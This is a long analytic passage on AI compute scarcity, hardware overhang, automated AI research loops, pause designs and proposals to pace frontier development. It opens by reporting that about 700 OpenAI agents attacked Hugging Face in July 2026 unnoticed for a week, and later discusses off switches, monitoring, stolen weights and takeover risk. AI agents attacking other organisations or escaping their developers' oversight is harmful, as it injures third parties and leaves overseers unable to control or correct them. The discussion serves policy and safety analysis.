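Supervision and off switches are useful only if somebody knows what the hardware is doing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from July 11 to 13, 2026, but OpenAI did not trace the attack to them until July 20. According to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents had taken part, and OpenAI called that figure accurate.

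Seven hundred agents is a small number by the standards of the first premise, since OpenAI could have run 1,740 instances of the most expensive system. The agents were OpenAI's own, but the company did not realise they were responsible until a week after the attack ended, so the power to switch them off was of little use during that week.

A defender of early deployment can reply that these agents were cheap, so nobody had much reason to watch each one. At $2,000 an hour, running 700 agents for three days would have cost about $100 million, and any company would want to know what it was getting for the money. That is plausible, but a bill only shows how much compute the agents used. Managers worried about cost may care more about whether the work is finished than about how the agents are doing it. A high price gives the developer a reason to pay attention and makes supervisors relatively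 cheap, but it doesn't ensure anyone looks for the right things.

### A whole data centre or a single server

The number of instances that can run at once depends on how much hardware each one needs. At one extreme, each instance needs a data centre as large as Colossus 1, with 300,000 accelerators, and costs $600,000 an hour. All the AI chips sold by mid-2026 could run about 100 such instances. At the other extreme, each instance needs a server with eight accelerators, and the same chips could run about 3.9 million instances.

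| Kind of control | One data centre per instance | One server per instance |
|---|---|---|
| Few instances to supervise | Intact | Lost, except for monitoring by other AI models |
| Known sites with an off switch | Intact if the chips have to be together | Lost, except for instances the developer hosts |
| Rationing of users | Intact for developer, cloud owner and state | Only the developer's, while the weights stay secret |
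| Little hardware for a stolen copy | Intact against criminals, weak against large states | Lost |

If each instance needed its own data centre, a government could station inspectors at every site in its territory, and a few governments could cover most of the world. Criminals could hardly run a stolen copy, because they would need to take over one of the largest data centres on Earth, but a state that had data centres of that size could run one. The threshold objection also still applies, since a system of this size might be the most capable in the world.

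If each instance needs only one server, the developer's remaining control comes from keeping the weights secret, not from scarce compute. As long as the developer hosts every copy, it can refuse customers, monitor what the instances write and shut them down. If someone steals or publishes the weights, it can do none of this to copies that others run. A state would then have to track individual servers. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute governance, partly to protect privacy, and that exemption might cover a near-AGI system that runs on one server.

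Current frontier agents each use the equivalent of four accelerators or fewer, which is already less compute than in the single-server case. A near-AGI agent would need at least 250 times as much compute to occupy 1,000 accelerators, and even then the off switch would work only if those accelerators had to be in the same place.

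## Whether deployment itself ends the scarcity

The fourth premise is that deploying a near-AGI system does not itself end the scarcity. Critics doubt this because of two feedback loops. In the investment loop, revenue from a useful system pays for more chips, so the stock of hardware grows faster than it otherwise would. In the software loop, the developer uses its expensive system for AI research, and the system finds ways to run more instances on existing chips.

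The investment loop raises the number of instances, but it doesn't make each one cheaper at first. Factories can't increase chip shipments quickly, so the extra demand raises the price of existing chips. If the price of an accelerator-hour rises from $2 to $4, an instance that needs 1,000 accelerators costs $4,000 an hour instead of $2,000. If costs are otherwise falling tenfold a year, the scarcity then lasts almost four months longer. The software loop reduces the hardware each instance needs, so it makes instances cheaper and more numerous at the same time.

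### Altman's chip plans

In February 2024, a year after Altman's footnote about overhang, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Even 1 per cent of that sum would have nearly doubled the world's yearly spending on chip-making equipment. Critics said that trying to make compute plentiful as fast as possible contradicted his case for short timelines, which rested partly on their leaving a smaller compute overhang. More chips also speed up AI without helping anyone understand it, so OpenAI can't defend making them as it often defends its work on capable models, by saying that safety research needs them.

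Some people defended the plan in online discussions. They feared a large stock of chips suddenly starting to run powerful AI, and thought a steady flow of new chips would not have that effect. If every chip goes into service as soon as it leaves the factory, they argued, developers keep seeing how slightly larger systems behave. A critic answered that anyone worried about having too many chips plugged in everywhere should not want to make more of them.

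The critic is right if "overhang" has its 2018 meaning, which covers chips already in use as well as idle ones. The defence holds only if each new system is barely better than the last. Altman's inconsistency illustrates the investment loop, though it doesn't make his 2023 argument false. His company's success with deployed products gave it a reason to want more chips and a chance of paying for them.

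In a later forum post, one writer asked people to stop appealing to compute overhang, saying the argument had always been weak and had become indefensible now that progress in AI had greatly accelerated chip making. A commenter pointed to the power plants that companies were building or restarting for data centres. Another argument in the discussion was that hurrying directly makes dangerous systems arrive sooner and indirectly reduces the overhang. Indirect effects are sometimes larger, but people who rely on one should have numbers to support it.

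### What four companies spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). At the end of October they still expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion, a range that also appears in EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts their third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, which is 84 per cent more than a year earlier and 84 per cent of their 2024 total, which was therefore about $250 billion.

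In the autumn of 2025, investors expected the big technology companies to spend $420 billion in 2026, according to TheStreet Pro's *Major Capital Spending Ramps Confirmed by Big Tech Holdings*. The actual figure will be about 75 per cent higher.

Customers are paying for some of the new hardware. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue rose 103 per cent to $30.7 billion, and revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose 48 per cent. The ynet article *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* attributes Google's increase to demand for computing and AI. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) also links the growth to AI.

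But the companies are running out of their own money to invest. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $496.7 billion on fixed assets and took in $498 billion in cash from operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish report that counts spending slightly differently from Fitzgerald. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have stopped buying back shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow would cover.

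AI developers depend on outside money even more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that developers' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year, but that their budgets come mostly from investors who expect future returns. Investment can therefore outpace revenue, but it can also stop if investors lose confidence while customers are still paying. A near-AGI system that earned a great deal would make investment less dependent on that confidence.

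### How quickly supply can respond

Defenders of early deployment can reply that money doesn't turn into chips straight away. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to its lead time, the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. The reason is that larger projects run into slower kinds of construction:

| What the developer has to do | Scale of investment | Lead time |
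|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investors are also likely to proceed in steps, paying for a moderate expansion and seeing the returns from its deployment before deciding on the next. When each step takes longer, they learn more slowly whether the money was well spent. If the 2025 trend had continued, a developer would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2030. Epoch AI expected the longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

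These estimates assume ordinary conditions, and determined builders have beaten them. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, finished the first part of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI also thought each tenfold increase might add only four months instead of eight to twelve.

Spending has so far shown little sign of slowing, but not all of it buys additional chips. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its investment budget to higher prices for memory chips, according to Tom's Hardware. In October it cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity, as Fitzgerald reports. Electricity and local opposition are also constraints. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from The Economist showing that opponents stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects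 in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion worth in three years. The $85 billion is less than an eighth of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.

These lead times matter because the scarcity may be short. If it lasts about a year, a data centre paid for with the new system's earnings would probably open around when the scarcity ends or afterwards, and a new chip factory would open years later. So the defender is largely right that a near-AGI system's earnings would do little to end the hardware scarcity it was deployed in.

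A developer that outbids other users for chips already running doesn't have to wait for factories, which weakens this reply. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had between a ninth and a seventh of the world's running AI chips, so in principle it could have expanded seven- to ninefold without any new chips, though long contracts would have slowed this down.

More importantly, companies order hardware years before they know exactly what will run on it. Earnings from today's chatbots and agents, and investment based on the hopes they raise, are paying for data centres that will be open when a near-AGI system arrives. Most of the investment loop's effect therefore comes before that system is deployed. Deploying weaker systems increases the number of chips available on the first day of near-AGI deployment, which is a problem for the first premise as much as for the fourth.

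### AI systems that do AI research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine what happens once AI systems can do all the work of AI research while the amount of hardware stays fixed. The software loop needs no new factories, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. But the easy improvements come first, so each new one takes more work. If the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work, progress from software alone keeps getting faster, which is called a software intelligence explosion.

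They illustrate this with a toy model. One AGI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to halve the hardware that an AGI needs. The same chips can then run two AGIs, and after the next halving they can run four. Everything depends on how many papers each further halving takes:

| | Papers needed if progress gets harder quickly | Time | Papers needed if it gets harder slowly | Time |
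|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AGI becomes 2 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2 become 4 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 4 become 8 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

When the number of papers triples each time, every step takes longer than the last and progress gradually stops. When it grows by only half, every step is shorter than the last, and the number of AGIs in the model becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, physical limits would stop this growth at some point, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

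Eth and Davidson measure this with a single number, the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency, or gains something equally valuable in ability, when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if the returns are greater than 1. With returns of r, the time for each doubling changes by a constant factor:

**time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)**

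The evidence comes from fields where researchers have measured both progress and effort. The central estimate of the returns is 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning problems), 1.6 for how efficiently programs learn from trial and error, and 3.5 for solvers of certain logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raise the figure for AI as a whole because these measurements leave out many gains in ability and several improvements that multiply each other. Their best guess, which is very uncertain, is between 1 and 4.

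### Experiments need compute too

All these estimates come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so some of the progress that seems to come from more researchers may have come from more chips. Each new generation of larger machines may also have made some discoveries easy, because nobody had tried to design algorithms for that scale before. If computing power stopped growing, these easy discoveries would run out.

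Eth and Davidson give several replies:

- more efficient software also makes experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them;
- researchers can often predict the results of a large experiment from small ones, as OpenAI did for some properties of GPT-4 with models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute;
- AI researchers with plenty of time could design better experiments, find bugs before running them and stop them as soon as the answer was clear;
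- some improvements, such as better prompts and better tools around a model, need few large experiments.

They still consider the objection serious enough to lower their estimate of the returns to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

Training time is another obstacle, since a new frontier model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion more than prevent it. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for instance, a developer can make each run three times shorter and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute.

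The fourth premise, however, doesn't depend on whether there is an explosion. A system that costs $2,000 an hour only has to become 40 times cheaper to match a $50 worker, which takes a little more than five doublings of efficiency. Eth and Davidson suggest that full automation might shorten the time for a doubling from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes one month, better software alone produces the fortyfold improvement in the following times:

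| Returns to research | Time until an instance costs 40 times less |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39 months |
| 0.7 | 11 months |
| 1 | 5 months |
| 2 | 3 months |

If prices kept falling tenfold a year, the same improvement would take nineteen months. With returns of 0.7, the software loop slows down over time but still ends the scarcity sooner than that. With returns of 0.5, it slows so soon that the ordinary fall in prices matters more. Within the plausible range of returns, the software loop could therefore be decisive or almost irrelevant.

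The table probably exaggerates the loop's speed at the start, because it assumes an enormous number of automated researchers. Eth and Davidson themselves point out that the first systems able to automate AI research might need thousands of seconds to do the thinking an expert does in one. Ten million such systems would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

Scarcity therefore slows the process that would end it. If OpenAI stopped serving customers and kept half of the chips it had at the end of 2025 for experiments, the other half could run only 870 AI researchers that need 1,000 accelerators each. Working around the clock at human speed, they would do as much work as about 3,650 people working 40 hours a week. That would be a large addition to any AI company's staff, but far fewer than the millions of researchers that a system needing much less hardware could provide. By definition,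 a near-AGI system also can't do all of the research, so people would still have to do the rest.

### What Davidson's model implies about timing

In 2023 Tom Davidson combined both loops in a computer model, in a report for Open Philanthropy. The main quantity is effective compute, which also counts improvements in software:

**effective compute of the largest training run = quality of software × computation per dollar × dollars spent**

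Davidson's takeoff starts earlier than the one in most of this discussion. It runs from the time when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the time when it could automate all of them. His best guess was that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first. The length of the takeoff is the time it takes developers to cover that distance:

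| Version of the model | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple version, in which AI doesn't speed up anything | 8 years |
| Full version, still without help from AI | 12 years |
| Full version, with AI automating part of research and the economy | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with different assumptions | about 3 years |

Davidson compares the simple version to a world in which nobody deploys the systems and developers only use them for demonstrations. The full version takes longer because it has more bottlenecks. Adding automation then cuts the takeoff from twelve years to five. If the model is roughly right, putting AI to work removes more than half of the time that defenders of early deployment hope to gain. Much of the effect comes from automating AI research and chip design, so a developer can shorten the takeoff without selling anything to the public.

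Using the model, Davidson also found a strong relationship between short timelines and a fast takeoff, contrary to Altman's claim that short timelines go with a slow one. If AGI is easy to build, it arrives early, and the distance from useful AI to AGI is probably small. Developers will also still be using only a small share of the world's chips for their largest training run, so they can increase that share very quickly. When Davidson lowered his median estimate of the training compute for AGI from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations, his probability of a takeoff in under a year rose from about 25 to 40 per cent.

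For a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier, because weaker systems start helping with research sooner. This second relationship fits Altman's claim better. In Davidson's model, shortening the takeoff by two years delays AGI by about three years.

Neither relationship alone means that hurrying makes a takeoff slower, since both compare worlds with different technology. But many of the model's shortest takeoffs happen because developers suddenly use a much larger share of existing chips for training, which they could not do if they were already using most of those chips for it. This supports using up the overhang early, though only the training overhang. The argument also requires that the chips be close to fully used, and in 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs.

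Some of the model's inputs are out of date. It assumed that AI could automate less than 1 per cent of cognitive tasks, and its median date for AGI was 2043. These assumptions affect the model's dates more than its comparison between versions with and without automation.

### How strong the software loop is in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the software loop with recent data. They call progress self-sustaining if it keeps accelerating even when the number of human researchers, the amount of compute and all other outside inputs stay the same. In their main calculation, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

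1. The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
2. The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and tripling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about seven points.
3. The response of research to capability is how much more research gets done when models score one point higher.

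Nobody has measured the third number directly, but it has to be at least 15 per cent for the product to exceed 1. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, when the best models scored about 16 points higher, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. The true figure is likely to be lower, because staff probably overestimated their own gains and research also needs things other than labour.

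By this estimate the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. With 9 per cent per point, the product of the three numbers is about 0.6. In the same model, a loop of that strength would eventually multiply the growth from additional people and chips by 1 / (1 − 0.6), or about 2.5. A developer could therefore shorten the period of scarcity considerably even without an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues mostly address a different question from Eth and Davidson, though their result looks more sceptical. They ask how much today's AI helps while people still do much of the work. Eth and Davidson consider what happens once AI can do all the research, so that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues' figure for the return to research, about 1, is within Eth and Davidson's range and at the border between a fizzle and an explosion. If that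 figure is correct, full automation could plausibly lead to either.

The loop also seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Forecasters had been cautious. When METR asked in August 2025 whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, the median expert gave it a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave it 8 per cent.

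Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI is likely to help most with improvements that a computer can check, such as making a model cheaper to run. A system could therefore reduce its own running costs before it was good at finding new ideas for training. But they note that such improvements can hit a ceiling. If a program already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, for example, using the rest can at most double its efficiency. The $2,000 system needs roughly five doublings, so the other four or so would have to come from elsewhere.

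There is also evidence that compute will stay a bottleneck. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms for pre-training have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. The best new algorithms may therefore help only on ever larger machines. If so, software progress would slow when hardware progress did. However, researchers may have found mostly this kind of algorithm because they expected to have larger machines. If chips stopped getting more plentiful, researchers would have more reason to look for other kinds.

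### How much would have been built anyway

If technology companies would have bought the same chips without any chatbots or agents to sell, early deployment did not cause those purchases. No one can observe what they would have done, but several pieces of evidence bear on the question.

The timing suggests that deployment mattered a great deal. Google and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion on capital investment in 2020, before chatbots were popular, and each plans to spend roughly eight to ten times as much in 2026. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because ordinary cloud computing was expanding. That expansion less easily explains why the companies now plan to spend roughly $730 billion in 2026, when the market had expected $420 billion. The gap appeared over the past year, while agents were spreading and cloud revenue was rising fast, although higher memory chip prices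 also contributed.

Customers had also committed to purchases in advance. S&P Global (2025) reports that Amazon's cloud business had $200 billion of signed but undelivered orders in late 2025, and Google's had $155 billion. These totals include ordinary computing, so they don't measure demand for AI products alone.

Investors' behavior supports the same conclusion. One economic model implied that investing $25 trillion in AI immediately would be best, a result Epoch AI considers dubious. Altman's $7 trillion proposal met with disbelief. Investors have instead funded one expansion at a time and checked the returns before funding the next, which they could not have done without deployed products to generate those returns.

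On the other hand, much of the money is a bet on systems that don't exist yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, but on average they expected gains over the next three. Investors with such expectations might have paid for a lot of hardware after seeing impressive demonstrations. Developers had also been increasing the compute in their largest training runs four- to fivefold a year since 2010, long before ChatGPT. For most of that time, though, they could rent what they needed for less than $30 million, so the trend didn't depend on new data centres. It could hardly have reached today's scale that way.

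Meta has no large cloud business selling computing power, and it uses much of its hardware for its own social networks. It plans to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly a fifth of the four companies' total, and at least part of that spending would probably have happened without chatbots. But Meta also competes with companies whose chatbots succeeded, so its budget is an imperfect measure of what the industry would have spent without chatbots.

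The answer also depends on whether one company or the whole industry holds back. If OpenAI alone had held back ChatGPT, another company might have released something similar within a year or two, and most of the hardware would have followed a little later. If every developer had held back, the effect on hardware would have been much larger. The case for early deployment is usually addressed to a single company. That company can truthfully say that its own decision affects the world's stock of chips much less than the whole industry's does, but then it can't also claim that its decision does much to prevent an overhang.

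A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which makes it 36 times larger after three years. If it had only doubled each year without deployed products, it would be 8 times larger after three years, and a new system could start with four to five times fewer instances. That difference is big for investors and data-centre builders, but it affects the number of instances on the first day less than whether each instance needs ten accelerators or a thousand.

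## Whether waiting would build up an overhang

The fifth premise of the case for early deployment is that hardware would keep accumulating if developers waited, so a later deployment would start with an overhang. This is the usual objection to holding back near-AGI systems. It covers two separate dangers. One is the training overhang, where developers might jump straight to a much larger training run when a pause ends. The other is an overhang in the 2018 sense, where they might finish a system when the world already has enough chips to run it in huge numbers. A pause that increases one of these dangers usually reduces the other.

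### Catching up or resuming

In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts compares two simplified models of what happens when a leading developer stops enlarging its training runs for a while and then starts again. In the catch-up model, the developer returns to an underlying curve of progress once the pause is over. In the resume model, progress continues from where it stopped, at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays all later progress by two years.

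Suppose the largest training run would otherwise grow fourfold a year, and a two-year pause holds it at today's size, which counts as 1:

| Years from now | No pause | Catch-up | Resume | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (pause ends) | 16 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 16 | 64 |

If developers catch up completely, the pause gains no time at all. The large systems arrive on the same dates as before, but nobody has seen the smaller ones that would have come first. If progress merely resumes, the pause gains the full two years and there is no jump. More generally, if developers recover a share c of the lost progress when a pause of T years ends:

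**sudden jump = c × T years' worth of progress**

**lasting delay = (1 − c) × T years**

The delay in AI's benefits and the jump in capabilities when a pause ends, measured in years of progress, always add up to the length of the pause. So it is inconsistent to object that a two-year pause would cause both a two-year delay and a two-year jump.

People who accept this can still disagree about pausing. In a 2023 debate, *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, a supporter of pausing argued that even if a two-year pause gained only six months, governments would have six more months to step in. In the formula, that makes c 0.75, with a jump worth eighteen months of progress when the pause ends. An opponent of short pauses thought this was not worth it. If developers were three years from dangerous AI, he might prefer a 50 per cent chance of controlling it after three steady years to a 10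 per cent chance after a two-year pause and a hurried eighteen months. The supporter thought researchers could not learn to control it in three years anyway, so it hardly mattered whether those years were steady.

Both percentages were illustrative, but the exchange shows that an overhang is a much stronger objection to a pause for someone who thinks the steady years would probably have been enough.

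### Why the truth lies between the two

Suppose a developer today attempted a training run of 10²⁸ operations, far larger than any it has done. If the result would be about as good as that of a run of the same size in a few years, developers are mainly short of chips and can catch up quickly once they have them. If most of the compute would be wasted, they also need time to learn how to use it. AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere between these two cases but doesn't know where.

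At least some catching up seems likely, because a developer that knows a pause will last six months can keep building data centres and preparing training data. It can also develop separate improvements and combine them in one large model afterwards, as the opponent in the 2023 debate pointed out. He expected less of this under regulation if the government might never approve the larger models, because companies would then risk wasting their investment. How much hardware accumulates therefore depends partly on how long people expect the limit to last.

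Developers can also enlarge a training run by taking chips from other work. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if the total stock of chips grew more slowly. A developer could do the same after a pause.

However, a training run of 10²⁸ operations goes better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. AI Impacts points out that a paused developer also loses some of the research help and investment that progress brings, as well as data and talented staff. Working on algorithms can't fully make up for this, because some improvements only become useful or visible in larger models. One reader of the AI Impacts entry disagreed, expecting that developers who couldn't get more compute would look harder for efficient methods, some of which would work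 even better once the limit ended.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some mathematical support to the resume model. It forecasts AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In its model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so progress in algorithms depends on compute too. If compute then grows at half its former rate, so does the time horizon. A horizon that was doubling every four months, for example, would double every eight. Developers who suddenly got more chips could train a larger model at once, but they would still lack the ideas that the missing experiments would have produced. The paper acknowledges that its assumption about algorithms, which rules out a software intelligence explosion, is contestable.

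The most specific estimates come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, and used its model to compare two ways of slowing down:

- If a developer postpones a pre-training run by six weeks but continues its research, dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later.
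- If a developer has to wait 14 days before using any new model for AI research, and this rule applies throughout takeoff, full automation of AI research comes about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

In the first case, developers recover about 95 per cent of the lost time. In the second, they recover little or none, because the rule slows research again with every new model. These are median results from an uncertain model, which Lifland thinks slightly underestimates the effect of postponing the run. But the difference makes sense, because pausing only large training runs leaves researchers free to prepare for the next one, whereas slowing research leaves them with fewer advances to use in it.

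### Fewer surprises, more copies

The two models have the opposite effect on the number of copies. If developers catch up completely, a near-AGI system arrives on the date it would have arrived anyway, and the world has no more chips than it would have had on that date. If progress merely resumes, the system arrives two years later, after two more years of chip building. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year throughout a two-year pause, the results would be:

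| Share of lost progress recovered | Sudden jump | Lasting delay | Chips available on the first day, compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (catch-up) | 2 years' progress | none | the same |
| Three quarters | 18 months' progress | 6 months | 1.8 times as many |
| Half | 1 year's progress | 1 year | 3.3 times as many |
| None (resume) | none | 2 years | 11 times as many |

Defenders of early deployment who worry mainly about the number of copies should therefore worry most about a pause that works. That case, shown in the last row, is also the one supporters of a pause hope for, since it gives them two full years and no jump. They get more time to prepare, but the system they are preparing for can start with eleven times as many copies.

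Better software would add to the overhang. If researchers kept cutting the hardware each copy needs to a third each year, a two-year delay would multiply the number of copies by a further factor of about nine. Weaker demand for chips would reduce the overhang, because some of today's chip building depends on selling AI products.

### When an overhang does harm

A training overhang is harmless as long as developers can't use it. According to AI Impacts, a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if developers can largely catch up and either the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it.

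A limit can end suddenly in many ways. A law may expire on a fixed date, or a court may strike it down. A government may repeal it because voters have changed their minds or because a rival country has done something alarming. Developers may also evade it by moving abroad or training in secret. Inspectors can find a training run of 10²⁶ operations much more easily than one of 10²⁰, but any fixed threshold becomes harder to enforce as computing power becomes cheaper and more common.

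A government can reduce the danger by deciding in advance how the limit will end. In the example of the two-year pause, developers could make a run 16 times larger on the day it ended. If the government instead let the largest permitted run grow eightfold a year, developers would take four years to return to the old curve. They would still progress faster than before the pause, but they would see the intermediate systems before they caught up. AI Impacts suggests either raising the ceiling gradually like this or replacing the fixed limit with safety tests for large runs.

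Lifting a limit on training gradually doesn't control how many copies of a new system can run, though. The chips exist whether the limit ends in a day or over four years, and their owners can switch them to the new system as soon as they have it. To control the number of copies, a government would have to limit it directly or limit the number of chips.

### Four ways to wait

"Waiting" can mean capping training runs, withholding a finished system from use, limiting chip production, or allowing training to grow at a slow fixed rate. Each policy in the table lasts two years, and the figures exclude improvements in software. Without limits, the largest training run would grow fourfold a year and the stock of chips 3.3-fold.

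| Policy | Chips, and so possible copies, after two years | Possible jump in training when the policy ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs stay at today's size | 11 times as many | 16-fold |
| Developers train but don't use the new system | 11 times as many | none |
| Factories make no more AI chips | the same | only what developers gain by taking chips from other work |
| The largest run may double every 18 months | 11 times as many | about 6-fold |

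The fifth premise is most clearly true of a finished system that nobody uses. Its weights already exist, so anyone who deploys the system after the wait, or steals the weights then, can start eleven times as many copies as when training finished. If the developer withholds the system from customers but uses it for its own research, that counts as early deployment, though the public has no chance to adapt gradually.

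A cap on training would let an overhang of chips build up, but whether capabilities would jump afterward depends on how the cap ends and how quickly developers can catch up.

The premise that hardware accumulates during a wait is false when governments limit chip production. AI Impacts makes the same point about anything that raises the price of compute. However, such a limit may not cause much delay. Developers could keep enlarging their training runs for a year or two by taking chips from other uses, and better software would let existing chips run more copies of a system.

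Slow growth in training runs is harder to judge, because its effect on the overhang depends on how fast the hardware supply grows. Some people have proposed letting the largest run double every 18 months, slightly faster than Moore's law. If the world's computing power doubles every two years, the largest runs gradually use up the available hardware, and the overhang shrinks while developers make moderate progress. But the world's AI chip capacity has been doubling about every seven months, as Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci* reports in Croatian, and at that rate the overhang grows. It would shrink only if governments also slowed chip production or the current boom ended.

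Another advantage of a rising cap, as felipecalerof explains in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, is that a government can tighten or loosen it as it learns more. The same is true of a tax. This flexibility matters because nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most valuable. A complete pause that begins and ends too early may even leave less time for the critical period, because developers catch up just as they reach it.

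### Pacing

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a slowdown that didn't fit the old choice between deploying and waiting. As Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described it, companies would keep training models but improve them more slowly, so that work on safety could keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
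2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for Forethought, defines pacing more precisely as companies deliberately running their research below its maximum speed, for example under a limit on compute, while continuing to deploy AI.

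If development is paced, people can keep using and studying existing systems while their successors come later. Altman didn't allow for this possibility in 2023, when he tied learning from use to AGI arriving early.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turned the idea into a detailed proposal on November 18. Each company would record every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the share of compute each purpose takes. An independent auditor would check the figures. The company would then move compute away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, such research falls from 64 per cent of the company's compute to 19 per cent. The share that serves customers rises from 19 per cent to 51 per cent, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4 per cent to 11 per cent.

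Sorting the jobs would be the hard part, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean would count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities research, whatever else it achieves. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think one more year most likely would not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up a more lasting system.

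IFP, an American think tank, proposes a similar shift of compute towards serving customers and developing new applications, but only if automated AI research passes a threshold at which it becomes seriously dangerous. Under either proposal, companies could probably sell the extra compute. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract has risen 60 per cent in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

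### Whether companies could move the compute back

They could, because the same accelerators can train one model and run another. A company would have to break or wait out its contracts with customers, and the auditor would notice the change, but it would not need to build anything. If the cap ended suddenly, the immediate increase in research compute would be:

**jump = share used for research without the cap / share allowed under the cap**

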